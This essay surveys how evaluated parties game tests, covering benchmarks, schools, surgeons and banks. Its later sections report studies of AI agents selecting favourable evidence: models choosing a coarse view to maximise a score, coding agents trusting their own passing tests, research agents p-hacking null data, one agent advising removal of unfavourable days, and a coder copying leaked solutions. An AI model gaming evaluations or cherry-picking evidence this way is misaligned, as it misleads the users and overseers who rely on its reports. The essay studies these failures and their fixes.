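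A product exactly as good as the existing treatment passes with a probability equal to the threshold, however large the trial is. Its maker would therefore run the smallest trial allowed and break even when

threshold = total cost / revenue

Hossain and colleagues call this the critical threshold. If the regulator sets the threshold below it, only companies with better products apply, so there are no false approvals. Lowering the threshold further has no benefit and deters more companies with useful products. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, but it may be above it if the regulator cares enough about missing good products.

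Regulators can misread the effects of a change if they look only at the applications they receive. A looser threshold may attract companies whose products are only slightly better than existing ones and often fail the test. The failure rate among useful products in trials can then rise even as more of them reach the market.

Hossain and colleagues used rough public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, and found that the usual threshold of 0.05 is close to the critical threshold for drugs with typical revenue. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the usual threshold may deter companies from pursuing useful drugs with modest sales.

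The two analyses count different costs for an attempt. Bates and colleagues count only the final trials, at $50 million, which gives a limit of 0.5% for a drug worth $10 billion. Hossain and colleagues include development, with a median fixed cost of about $650 million for cancer drugs, which raises the limit to about 6.5%. The higher limit applies to a company deciding whether to start developing a drug. The 0.5% limit is safer, because a company that finds out its drug doesn't work after paying for development will compare the possible revenue with only the remaining costs.

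The same formula shows why cost alone rarely deters repeated attempts at a software benchmark. If a run costs $1,000 and a winning score is worth $1 million, cost is a deterrent only if the benchmark is so strict that a model with no real advantage wins at most once in 1,000 runs. Otherwise the organiser has to charge more for each attempt or take control of the set.

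## Taking the choice of test cases and conditions away from the evaluated party

An evaluator that chooses the test cases can stop a party from leaving out the hard ones. The party may still prepare only for those cases, or take the test under unusually favourable conditions. How much of this the evaluator can prevent depends on where the cases come from and when the party learns what they are.

### Four ways to choose the cases

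The weakest arrangement is a public set of test cases that everyone must complete, with a result reported for every item. It costs little, anyone can repeat the test, and a party gains nothing by skipping items if blanks count as failures. But if 200 kinds of task matter to customers and the public test covers only 20 of them, a developer that prepares for those 20 can get full marks with a model that fails at the other 180.

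A hidden test set prevents developers from preparing for particular items. They usually still know the subject and format, and they learn a little more from every score the evaluator releases. Outsiders can't check hidden items for mistakes. The evaluator must also send the items to the model, and Epoch AI notes that a developer's own API (the interface through which other programs use its model) often has weaker data security than those of other hosting companies. An evaluator may therefore avoid the developer's API for a private benchmark, even though it is a natural reference for how the model should perform.

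With a random draw from a known pool, there is no secret to keep. The evaluator publishes all 200 tasks, waits until the developer has submitted its model, and then draws 20. If the developer has prepared for 150 tasks, the chance that all 20 are among them is

(150/200) × (149/199) × … × (131/181) ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. On average, the draw contains five tasks for which the developer has not prepared.

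The protection weakens quickly if the pass mark is lower or the developer can try again. Suppose the model passes every task it has prepared for and fails the rest. With a pass mark of 18 out of 20, it passes the evaluation 8% of the time. If the developer can ask for five fresh draws and needs to pass only once, the chance rises to 34%. A random draw therefore works best with a limit of one draw per submission.

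Scores from small draws are also noisy. This developer's model can do 75% of the tasks in the pool, but its score on 20 random tasks has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to 5 points with 50 tasks and 3 points with 100.

The strongest arrangement is for the evaluator to gather new cases after the developer has submitted its model, for example from recent events or newly reported software bugs. Nobody can have prepared for these exact cases, but collecting them is slow. According to *Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), HELM, a collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers were producing hundreds a year. New tests also become too easy over time. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that this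 happens to most benchmarks within months and that very good ones last a year or two.

| Source of cases | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set, every item reported | Dropping hard items | Preparing only for the test; private attempts | Low |
| Hidden set | Preparing for particular items | Leaks; learning from repeated scores | Secrecy, and less outside checking |
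| Random draw from a known pool | Preparing for a small part of the pool | Neglecting tasks outside the pool; repeated draws | A large pool, and noisier scores |
| New cases gathered by the evaluator | Preparing for any exact case | The evaluator's own blind spots | Continual collection |

None of the four measures stops a developer from testing many versions in private and submitting the best. But a hidden set or a late draw makes those private tests less informative, because the developer has to run them on different tasks from those in the evaluation.

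### Schools that changed which pupils took the test

In some evaluations, the cases are people, and the evaluated party has some control over which people are included. Suppose a school has 90 pupils who average 70 on a state test and 10 who average 40. The school's average is 67 if all of them take the test, but it rises to 70 if the ten weakest pupils miss it.

*Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (Greifner, 2006) reports how the economist David Figlio looked for this behaviour in Florida. Figlio examined 41,803 incidents at 504 schools between 1996 and 2000. In each, the school had suspended two pupils, so he could compare their punishments for the same trouble. In 60% of the incidents, one pupil received a longer suspension than the other.

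Lower-achieving pupils received 2.35 days on average, compared with 1.91 for higher-achieving pupils. That difference alone proves little, because schools punished low achievers more harshly all year. But the gap grew substantially around the time of the state test, and only in the grades where the results had high stakes, which a general tendency to treat weak pupils harshly would not explain.

Figlio did not know how deliberate the practice was. Jay Greene, an education researcher who had also studied the Florida test, accepted the findings but called the effects relatively minimal. Florida's education department argued that the incentive had disappeared in 2002, when the state began rewarding improvement instead of overall performance. That argument is weaker than Greene's, because a school rewarded for improvement still gains if the pupils it expects to improve least are absent.

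In Texas, Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, found that elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state test through special education exemptions, language exemptions and missing scores. The schools' gains on this test did not appear on a second, low-stakes test. Large increases in the number of pupils who repeated ninth grade or disappeared from school also accompanied higher tenth-grade scores. These are correlations, and a school might improve at what the state test covers without improving on another test. Still, a low-stakes test is a useful check, because a school has little reason to choose who takes it.

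A later Texas study, summarised by its researchers in Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, followed pupils into adulthood and found that schools responded to the same system in two ways. Schools at risk of the lowest rating added teaching time and maths courses for pupils who had failed earlier. Their pupils were later more likely to graduate from a four-year college, and they earned more at 25. Schools trying to reach the higher "Recognized" rating tended instead to classify low scorers as eligible for special education, which removed their results from the rating. Those pupils were later less likely to have completed college and earned less.

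The researchers recommend setting minimum standards without rewarding high ratings. An evaluator that wants to keep the rewards can instead base ratings on all enrolled pupils, give absent pupils a low default score, and have someone outside the school decide on exemptions.

### Surgeons who changed which patients they took

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons may know more about a patient's condition than the state's records show, so they could improve their figures by declining patients who were sicker than those records showed.

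In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They measured how ill each patient was by hospital spending in the year before admission, then compared the change in the two states that had report cards with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows how average prior spending changed between 1990 and 1994.

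| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| All heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

Heart attack patients are a useful comparison because they usually arrive as emergencies, so hospitals can't choose them. Their average health changed about equally in states with and without report cards, whereas the average health of bypass patients improved only in the states with report cards. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that report cards reduced the average illness of bypass patients by 3.7% to 5.3%, depending on the measure and the assumed starting date.

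The selection also distorted the apparent effect on deaths. Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, and earlier studies of New York had interpreted a similar fall as better care. But among all elderly heart attack patients, deaths did not fall and may have risen by about 0.45 points from 33%, although that estimate is only marginally significant. Patients who had been in hospital the year before did worst. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, when the rate for all heart attack patients was around 9%.

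The most important objection is that patients also choose surgeons. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) points out that once report cards are public, both kinds of selection happen together and are hard to separate. Dranove and colleagues did find better matching, with teaching hospitals taking a larger share of the severely ill. But the average bypass patient in the state also became healthier, which would not have happened if patients had only moved between hospitals there. Dranove's team also cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons admitted to accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards. The Medicare data can't rule out that some very ill patients decided against surgery themselves.

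The study has other limits. Only two states had report cards of this kind, so an unrelated change in those states could have affected the results. However, the shift towards healthier patients remained when the researchers compared the two states only with three neighbours. The data end within four years of the first report cards. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might stop operating and others might improve, which would count in favour of report cards.

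Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation, so that a hospital can't improve its figures by refusing to operate. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence that surgery there shifted towards healthier patients. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers expected reports based on those states' cruder records to have little influence on doctors.

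### Why an unpredictable test can broaden preparation

Counting every case in a pool doesn't help with cases the evaluator never thought of. AI developers often have private tests for abilities that no public benchmark covers, and Truong and colleagues ask how an evaluator could make developers care about those abilities too.

In their model, f(θ) is the score of model θ on task f, and μ(f) is how much the task matters to society. The evaluator wants a model with a high value of

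U(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ)

summed over all tasks, including tasks it doesn't know about. It announces how it will choose tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator then draws the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of test cases, the developer trains for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set, there is a possible world in which the resulting model is not the best one for society. Their proof adds an important task that the set leaves out, so it doesn't show that every published set actually fails.

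If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a list that the developer hasn't seen, the developer maximises its expected score, Σ π(f) · f(θ), where π(f) is the probability the developer gives to task f being drawn and f(θ) is the model's score on that task. Suppose that English, maths, coding and Swahili matter equally, and that a model's score in each is 100 times the square root of the share of effort the developer spends on it. The evaluator has tests only for English, maths and coding.

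| What the developer expects | Effort spent on Swahili | Average on the evaluator's three subjects | Average on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published test of three subjects | 0% | 58 | 43 |
| A random subject, with a 10% chance of Swahili | 4% | 57 | 47 |
| A random subject, all four equally likely | 25% | 50 | 50 |

Uncertainty makes the model more useful but lowers its score on the subjects the evaluator can test. An organisation that judges its benchmark by how fast scores rise would conclude that the random test made things worse.

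The benefit depends on the demanding assumptions that the developer knows about Swahili, thinks it might come up, and trains for the best expected score. In this example, the evaluator has no Swahili test, so the developer is wrong to think it might come up. Announcing the three subjects would remove the benefit.

The theorem's guarantee is also loose. It caps society's loss at 4B × d, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task and d is the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). In the middle row of the table, d is 0.15, so the cap is 60 points, but the actual loss is less than 3. When d exceeds 0.25, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the cap is greater than B, the largest loss possible.

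The developer gradually learns the evaluator's tasks through repeated tests. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds and there are M tasks in all, the upper limit on the loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + M). With 400 tasks and 20 revealed per round, this fraction reaches a third after ten rounds. With 5 revealed per round, it reaches 11% in the same time, but each score is twice as noisy.

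An evaluator can counteract the leak by adding the subjects it has neglected. Truong and colleagues suggest finding them through users' reports of failures, regular reviews of coverage, and checks on whether model rankings change with the selection of tasks. They simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and an evaluator that started with only the tasks requiring four of eight underlying skills. The loss kept growing unless the evaluator made corrections, in which case it rose and then declined. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which Truong and colleagues consider the default for many existing benchmarks.

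The simulation only shows what follows from the model's assumptions, because the simulated developers behave as the theory requires. It is still unknown whether real developers would broaden their training in response to a random test. The paper's formula for how many tasks to reveal is also impractical. It recommends revealing two tasks out of 400 when task scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the evaluator replaces a tenth of its task mix each round. The resulting score would have a standard deviation of 21 points, making it too imprecise to be useful for most rankings.

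### Who should set the order of the tests

When a party must pass several tests, the order of the tests can matter as much as their content. Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, start from two requirements for European banks. A bank's leverage ratio (its core capital divided by its total assets) must be at least 3% in their example. Its liquidity ratio (the assets it can quickly sell divided by the cash it expects to pay out over 30 days) must be at least 1. Banks report leverage quarterly and liquidity monthly, and some have reduced their liquid assets just before the end of a quarter and bought them back afterwards. Bankers call this legal practice window dressing.

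Suppose a bank has €29 billion of capital, €1,000 billion of assets, and €120 billion of liquid assets against expected payments of €100 billion. Its liquidity ratio is 1.2, but its leverage ratio is 2.9%, which is too low. If it sells €40 billion of liquid assets to repay debt, its leverage ratio rises to 3.02% and its liquidity ratio falls to 0.8. A regulator who checks leverage on that day and liquidity after the bank has bought the assets back will pass the bank on both, although the bank never meets both requirements at once.

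In Qiu and Shan's model, a party can change its measured attributes before each of two tests, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. The tester wants to pass as many qualified parties as possible and no unqualified ones. Qiu and Shan prove that if the changes are only cosmetic, a fixed, announced order with stricter tests is better for the tester than a random order, even though a party that doesn't know which test comes first finds it harder to pass them one at a time.

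The reason is that qualified parties also have to manipulate to pass a strict test. Suppose a candidate needs a true level of 70 to qualify, and everyone is willing to fake up to 5 points. The tester must then raise the pass mark to 75, and a candidate with a true level of 70 can pass only by faking 5 points. A random order makes manipulation harder for this candidate as well. With a fixed order, the tester has to set stricter tests to exclude the unqualified, but in the model it still admits more of the qualified than with a random order.

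Letting the evaluated party choose the order can help for the same reason. Some qualified parties can reach the pass marks easily in one order but not in the other. Unqualified parties can exploit the choice too, which may force the tester to raise the pass marks, so whether offering the choice helps depends on who applies and how strict the tests are. Qiu and Shan also prove that a tester can admit every qualified party and no others by asking each party a few questions beforehand, for example through a chatbot, and assigning it to one of two procedures.

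If preparation makes the party truly better, it works best instead to give the tests in a random order that the tester keeps secret, with the pass marks at their true levels, provided that the two requirements are different enough (geometrically, their boundaries must meet at an angle of at least 30 degrees). A party that doesn't know which test comes first finds it easiest to satisfy both at once. Truong and colleagues also assume that training for a task produces real ability at it, which helps explain why they too favour a random test. An evaluator choosing between the two designs should therefore ask whether the changes a party makes to pass will last after the test.

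In Qiu and Shan's model, tests have no random error, and the tester knows how much parties will spend to pass. If the tests were noisy, a tester who refused to pass any unqualified party might have to reject nearly everyone.

### How test conditions move scores

Two developers can test their models on the same questions under different conditions. Epoch AI compared four popular software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, and found that they word the prompt differently. The default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, is 0 in one package, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. Even the two packages from OpenAI differ from each other.

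Such details made no statistically significant difference on GPQA-Diamond, but the software around an agent can matter far more. The differences of up to 11 and 15 percentage points between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified are larger than many gaps between competing models. A developer that tries several scaffolds on the scored tasks and reports the best is selecting an input, just like one that tries several models.

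For open models, which many companies host, the choice of host can make an even larger difference. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests because of rate limits. When it requested three levels of reasoning effort from GPT-OSS through one intermediary, the setting didn't reach one of the hosts, so the model performed the same at all three levels on that host.

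In this experiment, the hosts' scores differ partly because Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries. Epoch AI doesn't normally do this for the scores it publishes, and the rule would be unfair in a comparison of models. But it is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how well a particular host works, because they would receive the same errors.

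Test conditions can also reveal the answers. The Decoder describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs. The test environment apparently contained the project's full history, including later changes, and the model copied existing solutions from it. An evaluator that sets the conditions therefore has to check them as carefully as the questions.

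Infrastructure failures can unintentionally change the set of questions, as when OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solves 334 of the 477 scores 70.0%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve. The missing problems alone could therefore explain a lead of up to 3.2 points over a rival that was tested on all 500.

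### Which conditions to fix

Developers have a good argument against complete standardisation: unsuitable settings make a model look worse than it is. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks, through its own API than through the common OpenAI-style interface. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies benefit from these claims, but the mechanism is plausible because a common interface may not support everything a model needs. If the same interface lowers one model's score much more than another's, identical settings can rank them in the wrong order.

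According to Epoch AI, the right scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. A standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out what the best systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. Adapting the scaffold to each model makes comparison harder and risks tuning the scaffold to the test. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with consistent, documented settings across models.

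An evaluator can accommodate both sides by separating the settings a model needs to work properly from those that make the task easier. The following division is a reasonable starting point for comparing AI agents.

| Condition | Who should set it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, grading and internet access | Evaluator | They determine what the score measures |
| Time, computing budget and number of attempts | Evaluator | More of them can raise any model's score |
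| Treatment of errors and missing tasks | Evaluator, before the run | Otherwise a party can rerun only its failures |
| API, temperature and prompt format | Developer, within limits | Wrong settings can disable a model's abilities |
| Scaffold | Evaluator for comparing models, developer for comparing products | The scaffold is part of a product but not of a model |

Developers should choose their settings on practice tasks and commit to them before the scored run. If a developer tries ten equally good settings on the scored tasks and reports the best result, luck adds about 4.6 points to its score on average when the noise is 3 points. If it tries them on separate practice tasks instead, the luckiest setting has no advantage in the scored run. The evaluator should also require one configuration for the whole test so that developers can't use a different one for each kind of task.

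Where the budget allows, the evaluator can run every model twice, once in a standard scaffold and once in the developer's own, and publish both scores. If the scores differ widely, customers can see that they will need the developer's software to get the advertised performance.

The developer's incentive reverses in tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, because a low score may let it release a model with fewer restrictions. Poor settings then help the developer, since a model could pass as safe because its tools were broken or its budget was too small. The evaluator should therefore look for the settings that bring out the model's full ability, with the developer's technical help but without needing its permission.

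## When an AI agent picks the evidence for its own claim

When the evaluator sets the tasks and conditions, an AI agent may still choose the evidence for its answer. A coding agent picks the tests it runs before it reports that a program works, and a research agent picks the analysis behind its finding. Oikonomou and Raonic ran an experiment in which the agent controlled only this choice of evidence.

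### Recovering an equation from simulated data

The task is to work out which equation produced some simulated data. Suppose a computer simulates dye in a pipe of moving water. The concentration u at each point x changes over time t because the current carries the dye along and because the dye spreads out. The equation has one term for each process:

∂u/∂t = a·∂u/∂x + b·∂²u/∂x²

Software that searches for such equations starts with a list of terms that might appear on the right-hand side. Oikonomou and Raonic's list had eight terms, and the software considered every combination of one, two or three of them, which makes 8 + 28 + 56 = 92 candidates.

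A fixed verifier fits the candidates to the data and selects one, mainly by its residual, which is the mismatch left after fitting as a fraction of the quantity being fitted. If the selected candidate's residual is at most 0.05 and it passes some further checks, the verifier marks the equation as identified. If the residual is 0.20 or more, the verifier reports that the list lacks a term the true equation needs. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

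The verifier receives only a summary of the simulation, made of integrals that multiply the data by smooth waves called test functions and add up the results over space and time. This is a standard way to avoid calculating derivatives from noisy data. The agent chooses one of twelve permitted summaries, or views, each of which combines 7, 13 or 25 moments in time with two to five test functions in time. It cannot change the data, the list of terms, the verifier or the thresholds, and every view is correctly calculated from the same simulation.

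### How a coarse view hides the right answer

The test functions in time are sine waves, each oscillating faster than the last. Seven samples are too few to integrate the fastest one accurately. For example, the integral of sin(5πs) from s = 0 to s = 1 is 0.127. Simpson's rule, which the study uses for integration, gives 0.252 with 7 samples and 0.127 with 25. For the slowest wave, sin(πs), 7 samples give the correct value of 0.637.

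A view with 7 samples and five test functions therefore contains some badly wrong integrals, and no candidate equation fits them. The verifier has no way to tell this numerical error from a missing term. In the study's worked case, the true equation has the two terms shown above, and both are on the list. These are four of the twelve views:

| View | Residual | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
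| 7 samples, 2 test functions | 0.017 | Identified (correct) | 10.66 |
| 7 samples, 5 test functions | 0.953 | Term missing (wrong) | 13.77 |
| 25 samples, 2 test functions | 0.006 | Identified (correct) | 10.87 |
| 25 samples, 5 test functions | 0.024 | Identified (correct) | 10.52 |

Nine of the twelve views lead to the right equation, two lead to no verdict, and the one with the highest score leads to a wrong verdict.

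The numerical error occurs even when nothing is being scored. Oikonomou and Raonic ran the verifier alone on 600 simulations whose true terms were all on the list, using five test functions. It wrongly reported a missing term in all 600 simulations with 7 samples, in 27 with 13 samples, and in 13 with 25 samples.

### Why the wrong verdict pays

The score gives 10 points for any definite verdict, adds a margin that is meant to reflect how clear the verdict is, and subtracts a tiny charge for extra samples. The margin depends on the verdict:

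- for an identified equation, it is the smallest of three measures, one of which is 1 − residual/0.05, so it can never exceed 1;
- for a missing term, it is residual/0.20 − 1, up to a limit of 4.

In the worked case, the wrong verdict gets a margin of 0.953/0.20 − 1 = 3.77, while the best correct one gets 0.87. Even a perfect identification cannot score more than 1, and any report of a missing term scores higher than that once the residual passes 0.40. The agent can cause a large mismatch by choosing a coarse view, so the score should not reward one as if only a missing term could cause it.

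The main test used 1,800 simulated cases. In 300 of them, the true equation needed a term that was not on the list, so "term missing" was the right verdict. A simple program that always picked the view with the highest score reported a missing term every time, so it was wrong in the other 1,500. Oikonomou and Raonic use the term "evidence-view gaming" for gaining reward by choosing among permitted summaries of the evidence.

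A better score would prevent much of the damage. In a smaller set of 180 cases with complete lists, changing two constants in the score cut the number of wrong verdicts from 180 to as few as 13. But Oikonomou and Raonic searched for these constants after seeing the results, so the change might work less well on new cases.

### What three Claude models chose

The score-maximising program could not exercise judgment, so the study also gave the choice to three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model saw the twelve views with their verdicts, residuals and scores, but not the right answer, and made a single choice. The table shows the number of wrong verdicts in 180 cases where the list was complete.

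| Model | "Be accurate" | "Be decisive" | "Maximise the score" | "Report missing physics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 13 | 174 | 179 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 144 | 180 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 14 | 102 | 180 |

When told to be accurate, the models chose about as well as a rule that always takes the view with 25 samples and five test functions, which would be wrong in about 5 of 180 cases. They could evidently recognise a sound view. When told to maximise the score, Opus made the most mistakes, probably because it followed the instruction most faithfully. The fault lies at least as much with the score as with the model. The last column shows the risk of leading questions, since a user who asks an agent to find what is missing will nearly always get a report that something is missing.

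In separate prompts, the models had to name the least trustworthy view. Opus named the one with 7 samples and five test functions in 188 of 216 cases. Among those 188, it had chosen that view twice when asked to be accurate and 175 times when asked to report missing physics. Sonnet and Haiku showed the same pattern. These results suggest that asking a model about the quality of evidence, separately from any goal the evidence might serve, can produce a useful warning. They don't show that a model distrusted the view when it chose it, because the two questions were asked in separate calls.

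These results come from one company's models, making one choice at a time. An agent that works for hours and sees the verifier's response to each attempt might behave differently.

### Fixing the view or requiring agreement

An evaluator can fix one view in advance so that the agent can't choose it, or require several views to agree. Under the study's agreement rule, the verifier abstains unless the views with two, three, four and five test functions all give the same definite verdict at the same number of samples. Coverage is the share of cases that get a definite verdict.

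| Cases | How the view is chosen | Correct | Wrong | No verdict | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (1,800) | Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 | 100% |
| Main test (1,800) | Fixed: 25 samples, 5 test functions | 1,442 | 41 | 317 | 82.4% |
| Main test (1,800) | Agreement of four views | 1,435 | 3 | 362 | 79.9% |
| PDEBench (900) | Highest score | 828 | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| PDEBench (900) | Fixed: 25 samples, 5 test functions | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
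| PDEBench (900) | Agreement of four views | 645 | 0 | 255 | 71.7% |

In the main test, agreement prevented 38 wrong verdicts but also 7 correct ones. That is worthwhile unless the harm from a wrong verdict is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

On PDEBench, a public collection of simulated physics problems, the fixed view was right in all 900 cases, so agreement had no errors to prevent. Agreement withheld a verdict in 255 of those cases and used about 3.8 times as much computing effort, by the study's measure.

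The score-maximising program made the opposite mistake on PDEBench. In 69 of its 72 errors, it accepted an equation that lacked the diffusion term. These 69 errors come from only 23 simulations, each at three noise levels, so they are weaker evidence than 69 independent errors would be. The wrong equations typically had a residual of 0.003 in the chosen view, compared with 0.009 for the right equations in the fixed view. An evaluator that picked the view with the closest fit would therefore have made the same mistake.

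All 69 errors came from the view with 25 samples and two test functions. In the main test, the view with those settings never wrongly reported a missing term in 1,500 cases, while the fixed view did so 41 times. The two benchmarks use different kinds of test functions, but the reversal shows that a view that works well on one type of problem can fail on another. Before settling on a fixed view, an evaluator should try it on cases with known answers that resemble the real ones. Agreement is the better choice when no such cases exist and the evaluator can accept leaving some claims undecided.

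A rule can also combine the two. One rule in the study started with 7 samples and compared the verdicts from two and five test functions. If the verdicts disagreed or either was indefinite, it took more samples, up to 49, and stopped without a verdict if that didn't settle the matter. In 1,800 cases, this rule gave 1,505 correct verdicts and 1 wrong one, while a fixed view with 49 samples and five test functions gave 1,501 correct and 23 wrong. The agent has no choice to make under this rule, because disagreement automatically triggers more sampling.

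Agreement among views is weak protection against an error they share. The views all use the same data and verifier, and the larger sets of test functions contain the smaller ones. In a harder set of problems, the verifier was right only 57% of the time even with noiseless data and its finest view. Agreement produced 6,761 wrong verdicts in 15,000 cases there, compared with 1,322 for the fixed view, which abstained more often. Noise has a similar effect. When Oikonomou and Raonic raised it from at most 0.5% in the main test to 5%, four agreeing views were wrong in 155 of 240 cases. An evaluator should therefore establish that the verifier works under good conditions before considering who picks the view.

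These tests used only simulated data, and the agent could only pick from a prepared list. An agent that builds its own summaries could search for several that agree on a wrong answer, and the study did not test whether the agreement rule would still work in that case.

### Coding agents that test their own work

Coding agents produce their own evidence when they write tests for their programs. If an agent misreads a requirement, it can make the same mistake in both the program and the test, and the test will pass. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that such tests can reveal unusual cases and help locate faults, but that tests with wrong expected results can misdirect a repair.

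*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's own tests reveal. Ten coding agents worked on 73 software features, each divided into stages that extended the agent's earlier code. The agents could run any checks they liked but never saw the tests that decided whether a stage's new behaviour worked.

The agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test of their own. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a passing test from the agent should have raised confidence in its work by only about 2 percentage points. After a failed stage, the agents' tests were misleading. In 713 cases, an agent failed one stage and ended the next with its own test passing, but only 24.5% of those next stages passed the hidden tests. The rest often failed because the agent was building on a defect it had not noticed.

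The agents also discounted unfavourable evidence. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated to its own changes or older than them. Sometimes that is true, and it is easy to check by running the same test on the code from before the stage began. The agents ran this check in only 23 of the 321 cases. An evaluator can require it before accepting the explanation.

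Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests had passed and seemed to cover every requirement, yet the hidden tests failed. In every stage, the first missed expectation had a basis in the specifications or the existing code. The specifications stated it outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

Tests that other people wrote are somewhat better evidence, if the agent picks relevant ones. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the point when a test first passed. When the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, 72% of its repairs passed them. The figure was 60% both when it had run other tests from the project and when it had run only a script of its own, though that last group was 5% of the runs. Even in the best case, 28% of the repairs were faulty. An agent's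 tests are useful while it works, but the verdict should depend on tests that it neither wrote nor picked.

### Research agents that choose their analysis

A research agent has even more freedom, because a data set allows many reasonable analyses. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". The agents could choose any of nine outcomes at either of two dates, as well as the subgroup and the details of the calculation.

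An analysis fixed in advance would find a statistically significant effect (a p-value of 0.05 or less) by luck about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each once would give a 60% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁸) of at least one significant result. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna must have searched well beyond the list of outcomes.

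Gunsilius and colleagues' remedy takes advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a human researcher, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run a fresh copy of the agent on each. If the copies pick the original analysis more often when it looks favourable, its p-value is too low. The correction is

corrected p = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

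Here a is the share of copies that pick the original analysis on subsamples where its p-value is no higher than the one first reported, and b is the share that pick it on the other subsamples. If a equals b, the result did not influence the choice, and p stays the same.

Luna examined whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. It tried six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", at p = 0.0123. On favourable subsamples, 79 of 500 copies picked that analysis, compared with 32 of 500 on the others. The corrected p-value is about 0.030, so the finding is weaker than reported but still significant.

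In the simulated trials without any effect, the correction reduced Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 fresh runs for each analysis. However, it also misses real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance. This comparison favours the fixed test because it already targeted an outcome that had changed. Still, a researcher who knows what to test should specify it beforehand and keep the correction for exploratory work.

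The correction also assumes that nobody rewrites the agent's instructions after seeing results, but in practice people do. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. Some users asked whether any seven-day period would give a significant result, and in some sessions the agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for such requests.

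Not every agent selects its results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code and model calls from two research projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Of 11 people, 7 had expected cherry-picking, but the agents dropped the marketable claims they started with in favour of negative results. In one of Gunsilius and colleagues' applications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis whether or not it looked favourable, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when it looked favourable. An evaluator therefore can't infer one agent's behaviour from another's.

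An agent's choice of evidence also depends on what it sees beforehand. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested The AI Scientist v2, an earlier system that plans experiments and writes papers. The system proposed easy benchmarks 18% of the time when its instructions left out the best known scores on each benchmark, and 47% of the time when they included them. In another test, the system had to pick one of five finished experiments to report. At first, it never picked the one with the worst training and validation results. After the researchers swapped the test scores so that this experiment had the best one, the system picked it 49% of the time. Withholding the test scores until after the choice would prevent the system from using them to choose.

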